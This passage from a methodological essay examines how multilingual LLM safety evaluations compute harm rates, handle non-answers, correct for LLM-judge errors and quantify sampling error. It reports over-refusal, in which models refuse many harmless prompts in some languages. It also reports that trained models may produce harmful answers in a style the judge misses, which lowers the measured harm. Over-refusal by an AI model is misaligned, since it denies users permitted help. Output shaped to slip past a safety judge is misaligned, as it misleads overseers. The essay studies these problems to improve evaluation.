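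The preprint's text is also inconsistent. For high-resource languages, it gives the correct 20% for supervised fine-tuning but repeats the misprint in its figures of 14% and 45% for the other two kinds of training. For supervised fine-tuning in low-resource languages, it gives a reduction of less than 7%, but the rates show a reduction of 9.8 points. The corrections don't change the main finding, since every kind of training still reduced the harm rate more in high-resource languages, in both absolute and relative terms. Because the baselines are so close, the two measures were very unlikely to rank the language groups differently.

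Supervised fine-tuning in low-resource languages lowered the harm rate among usable responses from 80.4% to 70.6%, but the share of responses that were usable rose from 24.8% to 28.2%. As a result, harmful responses stayed at 19.9% of all responses.

Some of these figures have spread without their units. In *LSR*, a safety benchmark for four West African languages, Faruna (2026) writes that safety training reduces harmful output by approximately 45% in high-resource languages and only 20% in low-resource ones. Faruna credits the figures to a different paper, but they match those in Shen and colleagues' text for Meta's chat model. A reader who took them as relative reductions would use the published baselines to calculate harm rates after training of 42.6% and 64.3%, when the actual rates were 35.6% and 57.0%. The reader also wouldn't know that the original rates left out most of the base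 model's responses.

In *LSR*, Faruna defines the main measure as the proportion of English refusals that disappear in another language, which is a relative loss. The refusal rate was about 90% in English and about 35% in Igala, so the formula gives 61%. The paper instead reports 55%, the difference in percentage points, and makes the same error for Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa. Each language had only 14 prompts, so the rates themselves are rough.

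### How recent studies treat non-answers

In the Yoruba and Pidgin study, two native speakers per language scored 120 responses from each model in each language, rating harm, helpfulness and comprehension separately. The study reports harm rates over all responses and over non-refusals. The second denominator excludes refusals but keeps non-answers, the opposite of Shen and colleagues' choice. For Gemini in English, the harm rate was 13% over all responses and 41% over non-refusals, because the model refused 69% of the prompts. For Qwen3 in Yoruba, both rates were 1%, and only the comprehension score showed the model's poor comprehension.

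The paper's abstract reports that harm rates rose for most models in the Nigerian languages, which is true of Pidgin but not of Yoruba. Four of the six models had a higher rate in Pidgin than in English, while four had a lower rate in Yoruba. Three of the four with lower rates in Yoruba understood less than a third of the prompts, so the paper recommends reporting comprehension alongside any measure of harm or refusal.

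Comprehension is also hard to score. GPT-4o Mini scored 50% in English and 72% in Yoruba, but it is unlikely to understand Yoruba better than English. It refused 47% of the English prompts and 1% of the Yoruba ones. The annotators may have scored many of these refusals as not understood, because a stock refusal is little evidence that a model understood the request. Yet Gemini refused even more English prompts and scored 98%. Either its refusals referred more specifically to the requests, or the annotators treated the two models differently.

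Automatic checks take less work but detect less. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tested three open models in 18 languages with 385 harmful requests. They discarded a response as incoherent if software identified its language as neither English nor the prompt's, couldn't identify the language confidently, or found too many invalid characters. They also discarded responses under 20 characters. Nearly every response passed, which they took as confirmation that differences between languages reflected safety failures rather than poor output. But the filter doesn't check whether a response has anything to do with the prompt, so a model that copied out a Yoruba prompt could pass.

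Ifebi and colleagues counted a response as harmful unless a classifier labelled it a refusal. With plain translations, this gave Llama 3.1 8B a harm rate of 100% in Yoruba. The annotators in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* found harmful content in only 11% of the same model's Yoruba responses. The two studies used different prompts and translations, but the model refused no Yoruba prompts in either, so counting every non-refusal as harmful would have produced 100% in the second study too. Non-answers probably account for most of the difference between 11% and 100%.

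*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models with 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages, and GPT-4o labelled the 60,000 responses safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. The ambiguous label separates nonsensical answers from the other three categories, but it also covers vague, contradictory and incomplete answers. Some of these may have been cut off, since the researchers limited responses to 200 tokens (words or parts of words).

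Even so, the separate label for ambiguous responses lets a reader try both denominators. Across all responses, the unsafe share was 49.5% for Qwen 1.5 and 45.5% for Mistral 7B. Excluding ambiguous responses, which made up 30% of Qwen's and 6.4% of Mistral's, raises the unsafe shares to 71% and 49%. The true difference among usable responses could be smaller, depending on how many of the ambiguous responses were really non-answers. None of these shares is a harm rate on harmful requests, because a quarter of the prompts were harmless and the unsafe label includes factual errors.

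A nonsensical 30-word response in the prompt's language, with no harmful content or refusal phrase, would count differently in each of these studies.

| Study | Treatment of the response |
|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Leave it out of the harm rate |
| *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* | Keeps it in the total as not harmful and not understood |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | Keep it in the total as ambiguous |
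| Ifebi and colleagues | Count it as harmful, unless the classifier mistakes it for a refusal |
| Faruna | Counts it as compliance, but would count it as a likely refusal if it were under 20 words |

### What 12.8% agreement means

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's best-known figure also depends on how they sorted the responses. They report that all versions of a prompt received the same label from the same model in 12.8% of cases, and conclude that switching languages changes the safety judgment almost 90% of the time.

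That conclusion is too strong. With 12 languages, a single different label breaks the agreement. If each version independently had an 85% chance of receiving a prompt's usual label, all 12 would receive it only 14% of the time. The same paper gives consistency scores of 58% to 85% for individual models. Scores in that range can't average 12.8%, so they must measure something else, presumably how often single versions match.

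Some of the disagreements also have nothing to do with harm. The safe label includes appropriate refusals, but refusals also have their own label. If a model declines a request in both Hindi and Odia, one response could be labelled safe and the other a refusal. An evaluator interested in harm could merge the two labels and recalculate agreement, which could only stay the same or rise.

### Refusing harmless requests

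A model that refuses every request has a harm rate of zero, whether the denominator is all responses or only usable ones. To detect this, an evaluator also has to send harmless prompts and measure how often the model refuses them, which is called over-refusal. In *IndicSafe*, which included 125 harmless prompts per language, Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of them in Punjabi, 30.4% in Bengali and 24.0% in Odia. Its overall refusal rate of 35.3%, the highest of the ten models, is therefore poor evidence that it is cautious about dangerous requests.

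Aziz and colleagues measure what they call refusal selectivity, which is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones, in percentage points. A perfect model scores 100, while a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. In their low-resource languages, the three models refused 43.9% of harmful prompts on average and 9.8% of harmless ones, for a selectivity of 34.1. The low refusal rate on harmless prompts shows that the models generally weren't refusing at random, though there were exceptions in the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

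| Language | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 43.5% | 39.8% | 3.7 |
| Sinhala | 41.4% | 11.6% | 29.8 |
| Khmer | 31.1% | 7.0% | 24.1 |
| Burmese | 29.5% | 8.4% | 21.1 |
| Swahili | 22.9% | 9.0% | 13.9 |
| Amharic | 4.4% | 5.4% | −1.0 |

The model refused harmful prompts most often in Yoruba, but it refused harmless Yoruba prompts almost as often, so its refusals there had little to do with whether a request was dangerous. If refusals of harmful prompts were the only measure, Yoruba would rank as the model's safest low-resource language.

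Over-refusal can also make a mitigation look far better than it is. Aziz and colleagues tested AdaSteer, an existing mitigation, for comparison. It raised Qwen2.5's refusal rate on harmful Amharic prompts from 4.4% to 71.9%, but it also raised the rate on harmless prompts from 5.4% to 81.6%. Selectivity, the harmful-prompt rate minus the harmless-prompt rate, fell from −1.0 to −9.7.

Selectivity can also hide large differences between models. A model that refuses 40% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones has the same score as one that refuses 95% and 60%, though the first answers far more of the harmful prompts and the second is far less useful. Like any refusal rate, selectivity doesn't distinguish dangerous answers from nonsense, so an evaluator still needs the harm rate and the usable share.

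### The question behind each denominator

| Measure | Question it answers | How it can improve without better judgment by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of all responses | How often does a harmful request get a harmful response? | More non-answers or blanket refusals |
| Harmful share of usable responses | When the model deals with a harmful request, how often is the response harmful? | Blanket refusals, or gibberish in place of harmful answers |
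| Harmful share of non-refusals | When the model doesn't refuse, how often is the response harmful? | More non-answers |
| Refusal selectivity | Does the model refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones? | Gibberish in place of refusals to harmless requests |

The rate over all responses is the right one for estimating how much harmful output people receive from the current model. A developer can use it to estimate how many harmful responses a mitigation would prevent in L this month, if the test prompts resemble real requests.

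The rate over usable responses is more informative about a future version that understands the language better. If Llama 2's usable share in low-resource languages rose from 36.8% to 90.8%, its share in high-resource languages, and 57% of usable responses were still harmful, the harmful share of all responses would rise from 21% to 52%. This calculation illustrates a risk, but the actual share could differ because the prompts that a model already understands may be unlike the rest, for example shorter or with more English words. Better understanding could also help the model recognise dangerous requests.

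It also matters whether people try again after a non-answer. Suppose that each response to a prompt is harmful with probability h and is a usable, harmless answer with probability s, independently of earlier attempts. Someone who repeats the prompt until the model gives a usable response gets a harmful one with probability

h / (h + s).

Suppose 20% of a model's responses to a single prompt are harmful, 20% are refusals and 60% are gibberish. A person who asks once has a 20% chance of getting a harmful response. A person who keeps asking until the response isn't gibberish has a 50% chance, which equals the harm rate over usable responses. As with other repeated attempts, that chance may not equal the harm rate when the rates are averages over many prompts.

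## When the judge makes more mistakes in one language

The Language L example has so far used the actual number of harmful responses. Evaluators usually know only which responses the judge labelled harmful, and the judge is often a language model that may be weaker in languages with little training data. If it misses harmful answers in L that it would have caught in English, its mistakes distort the measured reductions in the two languages by different amounts.

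### The observed harm rate

A judge can mislabel a harmful response as harmless or a harmless response as harmful. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it labels harmful, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmful. A perfect judge has a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0%.

Let h be the true harm rate. The judge correctly flags TPR × h of all responses and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − h). The observed harm rate is the sum:

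TPR × h + FPR × (1 − h) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × h

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that two harm rates may not be comparable even if the judge is equally accurate on both systems. In their example, two systems each give harmful responses half of the time, and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet the measured harm rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful responses and flags 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second system. Accuracy doesn't distinguish missed harm, which lowers the measured rate, from false alarms, which raise it.

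### The effect on both reductions

Suppose that a mitigation lowers the true rate from b to n and that the judge's error rates stay the same. The FPR is then part of both observed rates and cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one from the other:

observed absolute reduction = (TPR − FPR) × (b − n)

With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%, the evaluator sees three quarters of the true absolute reduction. The FPR does not cancel out of the relative reduction, because it is still part of the baseline:

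observed relative reduction = (TPR − FPR) × (b − n) / [FPR + (TPR − FPR) × b]

If the FPR is zero and the TPR is the same before and after, the TPR cancels and the relative reduction is correct, even if the judge misses half of all harmful responses. Any false positives make the relative reduction look too small. If either condition fails, the relative reduction is correct only when errors happen to offset each other.

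Here is the running example with a judge that is better in English than in L.

| | English | Language L |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 95% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 5% |
| True harm rate | 8% to 2% | 40% to 28% |
| Observed harm rate | 9.4% to 3.9% | 35% to 26% |
| True absolute reduction | 6 points | 12 points |
| Observed absolute reduction | 5.6 points | 9 points |
| True relative reduction | 75% | 30% |
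| Observed relative reduction | 59% | 26% |

In the observed rates, L still has the larger absolute reduction and English the larger relative one, but both differences are smaller than in the true rates. The gap between the languages' harm rates is also smaller. After the mitigation, the observed rate in L is less than 7 times the observed English rate, while the true rate is 14 times the true English rate.

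The judge makes both kinds of error more often in L, but the relative reduction falls more in English, from 75% to 59%. This is because harmful answers are rarer in English.

### False positives when harm is rare

After the mitigation, 4 of the 200 English responses are truly harmful, and the judge flags 3.8 of them on average. It also flags 2% of the 196 harmless responses, or 3.9, so about half of its flags are false. In L, it correctly flags about 45 responses and wrongly flags about 7, so only 14% of its flags are false.

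The observed rate also can't be expected to fall below the FPR. If the mitigation had stopped every harmful answer in English, the observed rate would still have been 2%, and the evaluator would have reported a reduction of 79% instead of 100%.

The next table uses the judge from Language L and a mitigation that always halves the true harm rate.

| True harm rate | Observed harm rate | Observed relative reduction |
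|---|---|---|
| 40% to 20% | 35% to 20% | 43% |
| 8% to 4% | 11% to 8% | 27% |
| 2% to 1% | 6.5% to 5.75% | 12% |
| 0.5% to 0.25% | 5.4% to 5.2% | 3% |

When the judge and the proportional effect are the same in both languages, the mitigation looks far weaker in the one where the model was already fairly safe. Comparing relative reductions therefore tends to understate the effect in the language with the lower baseline, which is often English.

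Having people check the flagged responses is a fairly easy remedy. In the running example, the judge flags about 150 of the 800 responses across both languages and both tests. If reviewers correctly remove the false alarms, the FPR becomes zero. Between the two tests, the English rate then falls from 7.6% to 1.9% and the rate in L from 32% to 22.4%, which gives the correct relative reductions of 75% and 30%. The absolute reductions are still too small, because nobody has looked for the harmful responses that the judge missed.

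### When the mitigation changes the judge's errors

That remedy works only if the TPR stays constant, but a mitigation changes how the model writes, and the new style may be harder to judge. Suppose the true harm rate in L stays at 40%, but the judge's TPR drops from 80% to 60% on the new responses. The observed rate then falls from 35% to 27%, an apparent relative reduction of 23%, even though the true harm rate hasn't changed.

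Warnings could cause such a drop. In the joint test by the safety institutes, Vij and colleagues found that human annotators and the judge model disagreed most often about responses that opened with a warning or disclaimer and then gave harmful content. In many of these disagreements, the judge labelled the response acceptable. Training a model to add warnings could therefore lower the observed harm rate without removing much harmful content.

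A new response style can also hide real progress. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often mistook one model's distinctive safe responses for harmful ones, which rarely happened with other models. If the FPR in L rose from 5% to 15% for this reason, a true fall from 40% to 28% would be measured as a fall from 35% to 33%.

### The Multilingual Alignment Prism

*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) gives enough figures to estimate how a judge's errors changed. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model from the AI company Cohere to give fewer harmful answers in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic. All six languages have much more text available than Swahili or Yoruba, so they should be comparatively easy for a judge.

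The researchers paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts, about 900 in each. The writers marked each harm as global if people anywhere would recognise it, or local if a reader needs to know the culture or its history to see the full harm. About a third of the 7,419 prompts were local. The researchers left Serbian and Filipino out of the experiments because the model did not support them.

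The researchers used two test sets. One contained the native prompts as written. For the other, they machine-translated the English prompts into the other five languages, because native writers may differ in how severe their prompts are.

To make training data, the researchers took 100 native prompts per language and had a language model write variations on them. Two models answered each one, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. The researchers trained the base model on the preferred answers (supervised fine-tuning), then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair. In the main version, 15% of the training examples were about safety and the rest were general requests. GPT-4 then judged whether the finished model's responses were harmful.

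On the translated set, harmful responses fell by 54.7% across the six languages. On the native set, they fell by 79.0% in Arabic, 72.4% in Hindi and only 32.1% in French. The paper's introduction gives a reduction of at least 37% in every language, which doesn't fit the French figure. The researchers suggest that their methods may help most in languages that were underrepresented in the base model's training data. Judge errors that differ between languages could also have contributed to the variation.

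Global harms fell by 64%, from about 36% to 12.9% of responses, and local harms by 60%, from about 26% to 10.6%. Local harms increased in French. One explanation Aakanksha and colleagues offer for the weaker result on local harms is that GPT-4 may judge culturally sensitive examples poorly.

Native speakers also labeled a sample of responses from the base model and three trained versions. The paper reports the harm rate according to GPT-4, the rate according to the human raters, and how often the two agreed. If we treat the human labels as correct, we can calculate GPT-4's error rates from these three figures.

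For the base model, GPT-4 labeled 30.8% of responses harmful, the raters labeled 56.7% harmful, and the two disagreed on 33.2%. The sum of the two harm rates counts a response twice if both labeled it harmful and once if they disagreed, so the share that both labeled harmful is (30.8 + 56.7 − 33.2) / 2, or about 27.2%. Dividing that share by the raters' 56.7% gives a TPR of 48%. The remaining 3.7% or so that GPT-4 labeled harmful were false positives, and dividing them by the 43.3% that the raters labeled harmless gives an FPR of 8%.

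| Model | Harm rate, GPT-4 | Harm rate, human raters | Agreement | Implied TPR | Implied FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.8% | 56.7% | 66.8% | 48% | 8% |
| Fine-tuning only | 11.2% | 25.6% | 81.8% | 36% | 3% |
| Preference optimisation only | 22.3% | 38.3% | 75.3% | 47% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning, then preference optimisation | 14.4% | 30.5% | 79.7% | 40% | 3% |

For the version with both kinds of training, GPT-4 measured a reduction of 16.4 points, or 53%. The human raters measured 26.2 points, or 46%. GPT-4 therefore understated the absolute reduction and overstated the relative one.

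The two relative figures are close partly by luck. If GPT-4 had kept the error rates it had on the base model, it would have labelled about 20.5% of the new responses harmful and measured a relative reduction of 34%. It labelled 14.4% harmful because it missed more harmful responses and raised fewer false alarms. This change in its errors accounts for about 6 points of the 16.4-point reduction it measured. For the version with preference optimisation only, GPT-4 understated the relative reduction as well, at 28% compared with the raters' 32%. A developer relying on GPT-4's figures would have overestimated the difference between the two versions.

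Aakanksha and colleagues describe the agreement as high and take it as support for using GPT-4. But agreement is a poor guide to a judge's accuracy when the harm rate changes. A judge that called every response harmless would have agreed with the raters on 43.3% of the base model's responses and 69.5% of the fully trained model's. Much of the rise in GPT-4's agreement, from 66.8% to 79.7%, could reflect the larger share of harmless responses.

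It isn't clear why GPT-4 missed more. The harm that remained after training may have been subtler. GPT-4 had also chosen the preferred answers in the training data, so the trained model may have learned to write harmful answers in a style that GPT-4 accepts. The implied error rates are approximate, since GPT-4's harm rates are averages over ten random samples. The raters were asked about the prompt and response together, so some may have counted harm in the prompt. The published check pools all six languages, so we can't tell from it whether GPT-4 was equally accurate in Arabic and French.

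### Judges across languages

For each language in the safety institutes' joint test, Vij and colleagues report how often the judge model's labels differed from those of the human annotators. The rate was 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. It was 5% or less in English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili.

These rates don't follow the amount of training data, since Japanese has far more than Swahili. Differences in the prompts may explain part of the pattern. Jailbreaking prompts caused the most disagreement in every non-English test that included them. The Cantonese test had none, so its low rate isn't comparable with the Japanese one.

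A disagreement rate also doesn't show how far off the judge's harm rate is. The judge's Telugu figure would be wrong by 15 points if all its mistakes went in one direction, but exactly right if they were evenly split between missed harm and false alarms. A 15-point error would be about as large as the differences from English that the exercise found, though those differences are based on the human labels.

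Human labels have errors too. Annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Some disagreements were about what counts as harm. The Cantonese annotators reported that the judge accepted responses that encouraged a malicious idea as long as they gave no detailed steps.

Using several judge models doesn't remove the problem. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six judges the same 56 English responses to prompts about violence, crime and similar topics, along with Google Translate versions in five other languages. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

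| Language | Same safety label | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| English | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| French | 90.0% | 0.61 |
| Arabic | 91.2% | 0.60 |
| Farsi | 90.7% | 0.56 |
| Hindi | 89.5% | 0.48 |
| Telugu | 90.3% | 0.42 |

The judges gave matching labels about 90% of the time in every language. But judges often match by chance when one label is much more common than the other. Alpha, which corrects for this, was lower in Hindi and Telugu. On advice in regulated fields such as finance, alpha for safety was about zero in all six languages, although 74% to 79% of the labels matched.

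Individual judges also changed some of their labels when the language changed. In the violence group, Llama 3.3 70B gave matching safety labels in 97% of comparisons between language versions of the same response, and GPT-4o Mini did so in 85%. Without human labels, the study can't show which verdicts were right, and some translations may have altered the content. Judges that agree may also be making the same mistakes.

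Researchers often don't compare the judge with human or other reference labels in each language they study. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual or low-resource settings, four of them on safety or toxicity. In 23 papers, the researchers made this comparison in at least one language. Eight papers had no check of the judge, and in three of these, the judge was used on text in low-resource languages. Researchers who did check the judge may have done so in the wrong language. For example, one team built a judge for five languages and compared it with human ratings only in English.

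The review also describes an earlier study of nine languages in which GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people did when the human raters disagreed, most of all in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. If judges also rate safety too favorably in those languages, their TPR will be lower there and they will understate the harm rate.

### Translating responses before judging them

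Some evaluators translate responses into English first, as Shen and colleagues did in their Llama 2 study. This lets the judge work in its strongest language, but the result includes both the translator's errors and the judge's.

Let r be the share of harmful responses that are still harmful after translation, and c the share of harmless ones that become harmful. Assume that the judge handles translated English as well as ordinary English. The combined error rates are then

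TPR = r × TPR in English + (1 − r) × FPR in English

FPR = c × TPR in English + (1 − c) × FPR in English

Subtracting gives TPR − FPR = (r − c) × (TPR in English − FPR in English). Translation errors therefore always make the observed absolute reduction smaller than it would be if the judge scored perfect translations.

Suppose the translator preserves the harm in 80% of harmful responses and makes 1% of harmless ones look harmful. With the English judge from the running example, the combined TPR is 76% and the FPR is 2.9%. The observed rate in L falls from 32.3% to 23.5%, a reduction of 8.8 points or 27%. Judging the original text gave 9 points and 26%, so translating first barely changes either figure. It causes fewer false alarms but misses more harm. With a better translator, or a judge that barely understands L, translating first would be better.

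These numbers are invented, and there is little direct evidence on how large r and c are in practice. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that translation can change a verdict, though they translated out of English. A translator might soften an insult, lose a local expression or turn gibberish into a fluent sentence. An evaluator can test the method by having native speakers label a sample of the original responses. If people label the English translations instead, they can't see what the translator lost.

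### Correcting the rate with human labels

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can reverse their effect. Solving the formula for the true harm rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who proposed it for medical screening tests in 1978. For L, it gives the correct baseline of (35 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 40%.

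Several recent papers apply the estimator to model judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses it to estimate the share of correct answers, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way as above. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the version for failure rates, which include harm rates. This version requires the judge to do better than guessing, meaning that its TPR must be higher than its FPR.

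*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the formula in reverse to convert a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the observed rate. If a developer wants the true harm rate to stay below 5%, the observed rate must stay below 6.7% in English and 8.8% in L. Using the same observed limit for both languages would be stricter in one than in the other.

To estimate the TPR and FPR, people label a sample of responses that the judge has also labelled. The sample adds uncertainty of its own. Suppose that the judge labels N responses and that the human-labelled sample contains m₁ truly harmful responses and m₀ truly harmless ones. If o is the observed rate and h the corrected one, Lee and colleagues' variance formula becomes

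[o(1 − o)/N + (1 − h)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + h² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

The first term shrinks as the judge labels more responses, but the other two depend only on the human labels, so more machine judgments can't remove the uncertainty from the human sample, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out. Dividing by (TPR − FPR)² makes the whole variance larger when the judge is poor. At a difference of 0.75, as in L, the variance is 1.8 times as large as the terms in brackets, and at 0.4, roughly GPT-4's level in the *Prism* study, it is more than 6 times as large.

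Suppose the evaluator has 400 human-labelled responses from L, with 100 truly harmful and 100 truly harmless responses from before the mitigation and the same numbers from after it. Even with unlimited machine judgments, the 95% margin of error on the corrected 12-point reduction would be about 7 points. If people instead labelled 200 random responses from each version and the evaluator ignored the judge, the margin would be about 9 points, so the judge helps only modestly.

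Low harm rates are harder to correct for the judge's mistakes. If the true rate in English is 2%, using 100 harmless responses would leave a margin of error of nearly 3 points, which is larger than the rate itself. Reducing that margin to half a point would take about 3,300 human-labelled harmless responses, and with that many labels, people could measure the harm rate directly about as well. Finding 100 truly harmful responses by random sampling would also mean reading about 5,000 responses.

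Lee and colleagues therefore recommend labelling a small pilot sample of harmful and harmless responses, then giving more of the remaining labels to whichever group adds more uncertainty. When harm is rare, most of the labels should go to harmless responses, because small errors in the estimated FPR matter most.

The corrected rate can also be negative. If the judge flags 1.5% of responses and the estimated FPR is 2%, the result is about −0.5%. This may be due to chance, or the FPR may have been estimated on responses that were harder to judge. Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at 0% and 100%, but a strongly negative estimate is a reason to recheck the error rates.

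### A separate sample for each language and condition

Human labels are expensive, so an evaluator may want to measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them everywhere. Lee and colleagues show that the estimator still works on a different mix of responses if the judge's error rates depend only on the true label, but this assumption often fails in multilingual safety tests.

Correcting the results in L with the English error rates would give a fall from 35.5% to 25.8%, a reduction of 9.7 points. This is only slightly closer to the true 12 than the uncorrected 9. The report would describe the figures as corrected even though most of the error remained.

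Reusing a judge's error rates from before a mitigation to correct the results after it can make the estimated relative reduction less accurate than no correction would. In the *Prism* study, GPT-4 put the trained model's harm rate at 14.4%. Correcting that with GPT-4's error rates on the base model would have given 15%, but human raters found 30.5%. The estimated relative reduction would have been 73%, compared with 53% without correction and 46% according to the raters.

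Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an even worse case in a test of correct answers rather than harm. On a set of biology questions, one model was 4.8 points more accurate than another, but a judge's raw labels put the more accurate model 12.7 points behind. After a correction that used the same error rates for both models, it was 33 points behind, with an interval from −49 to −19. Correcting each model separately gave a difference of about zero, with an interval from −64 to +53. The judge was hardly better than guessing on one of the models, and a better correction formula could not fix that.

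Another method, PPI++, did better. It starts from the human-labelled rate in a sample of the model's own responses and adjusts it by comparing the judge's rate in that sample with the judge's rate on the full test. If the judge is poor, the adjustment is small and the estimate stays close to the human-labelled rate. In the biology test, PPI++ correctly put the first model ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 6 to 24 that still excluded the true value.

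Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR for each model and checking whether it differs between them, but warns that similar values don't prove that the models can share a correction. In *Prism*, TPR − FPR was 0.39 for the base model and 0.37 for the trained one, so this check would have raised little concern. But TPR had fallen by about 8 points and FPR by about 5, and the shared correction went badly wrong. Evaluators should therefore compare the models' TPRs and FPRs separately.

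Comparing one mitigation in English and L therefore requires four human-labelled samples, one before and one after the change in each language. Labellers should read the responses in the original language, without knowing which version produced each response or what the judge decided.

A developer who can't do this can still calculate how much the judge's TPR would have to change to explain the result. In L, the observed rate fell from 35% to 26%. If the true rate had stayed at 40% and the FPR at 5%, the TPR would have had to drop from 80% to 58%. The largest drop among the *Prism* models was about 12 points, so 22 points seems unlikely, though that study covered other languages and a different judge. A drop of 8 points would still account for about a third of the apparent reduction.

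## How many prompts a claim needs

The harm rates in Language L would be uncertain even if the judge made no errors. The developer tested 200 of the many harmful requests that users might send, and another 200 of the same kind would have given somewhat different rates. This variation, called sampling error, can make a useless mitigation look helpful or hide a real improvement.

### The error in one harm rate

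Suppose that the n prompts are a random sample of the requests of interest and that each gets one response. If the harm rate is h, its standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

√[h(1 − h) / n].

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate. If evaluators repeated the test many times with fresh prompts, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. The 40% baseline rate in L has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so its interval runs from 33% to 47%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many prompts.

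This formula fails when harm is rare. If none of 75 responses is harmful, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which would mean the model is never harmful. But a model with a true harm rate of 4% would also give no harmful responses to 75 prompts about one time in 20.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval includes every possible true rate within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, where the standard error is calculated from that possible rate rather than the measured one. For 0 harmful responses out of 75, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 4.9%. For the English rate after the mitigation, 4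 of 200, it runs from 0.8% to 5.0%, while the simple formula gives 0.1% to 3.9%.

### Counting the prompts that changed

The developer used paired prompts, so it can count how many responses changed. Suppose that in L, 36 responses changed from harmful to safe and 12 changed from safe to harmful. "Safe" again means any response that isn't harmful.

| Language L | Safe after | Harmful after | Total |
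|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful before | 36 | 44 | 80 |
| Safe before | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Total | 144 | 56 | 200 |

If the mitigation had no effect, random variation in the responses would still change some results, but about equally often in each direction. McNemar's test checks whether the split is too uneven for that. It squares the difference between the two kinds of change and divides by their sum:

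(36 − 12)² / (36 + 12) = 12.0

If there were no real effect, a value above 3.84 would occur in about 5% of tests, and a value of 12.0 or more in about one test in 1,900, which gives a p-value of 0.0005.

The test doesn't give the size of the reduction, so the developer also needs an interval. If c is the number of prompts that changed, d the net number that turned safe and N the number of prompts, the standard error of the absolute reduction is

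√(c − d² / N) / N.

With c = 48, d = 24 and N = 200, the standard error is 3.4 points, and the reduction is 12 points plus or minus 6.6. If the developer treated the paired results as coming from two separate sets of prompts, the margin would be 9.2 points.

Pairing increases precision because some prompts are harder than others for both versions of the model. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this gain "free" because it requires no extra prompts. In simulations of matched patients, *Comparing paired vs non-paired statistical methods of analyses* found that ignoring the matching made intervals 5 to 17% longer. In the Language L example, ignoring the pairing makes the interval 40% longer.

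Readers usually can't calculate the paired interval from published harm rates. The fall from 80 harmful responses to 56 could come from as few as 24 changed prompts, all from harmful to safe, or as many as 136. The margin would be 4.5 points with 24 changed prompts and 11.3 with 136. *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* (Hirji and Fagerland, 2011) shows how to recover the missing counts from an accurate p-value. Here, a McNemar statistic of 12.0 and a net change of 24 imply 24² / 12 = 48 changed prompts, of which 36 became safe and 12 became harmful. The same problem is common in medicine. Of 20 studies that called themselves matched case-control studies, only nine had calculated and reported a correct interval.

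The simple versions of these methods are less reliable when few prompts change. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives the example of 21 children tested for a lung problem before and after a transplant. Seven developed the problem and one recovered. The ordinary McNemar test gives p = 0.034, while an exact test, which calculates p from coin-flip probabilities, gives p = 0.070. The mid-p test, which counts half the probability of the observed split, gives p = 0.039.

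Fagerland and colleagues compared the tests in 9,595 scenarios with no real effect and a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. The exact test was too conservative, with an average false-positive rate of 2%. The ordinary test's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but by at most 0.4 percentage points. The mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5%, and they recommend that test for samples of any size.

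The simple interval for the absolute reduction also tends to be too narrow in small samples, according to *Confidence intervals for Paired Proportions in SAS*, a guide for medical statisticians. One correction, by Bonett and Price, adds one imaginary prompt to the count for each kind of change. In L this changes the interval only slightly, from 5.4–18.6 points to 5.2–18.5 points.

### Intervals for relative reductions

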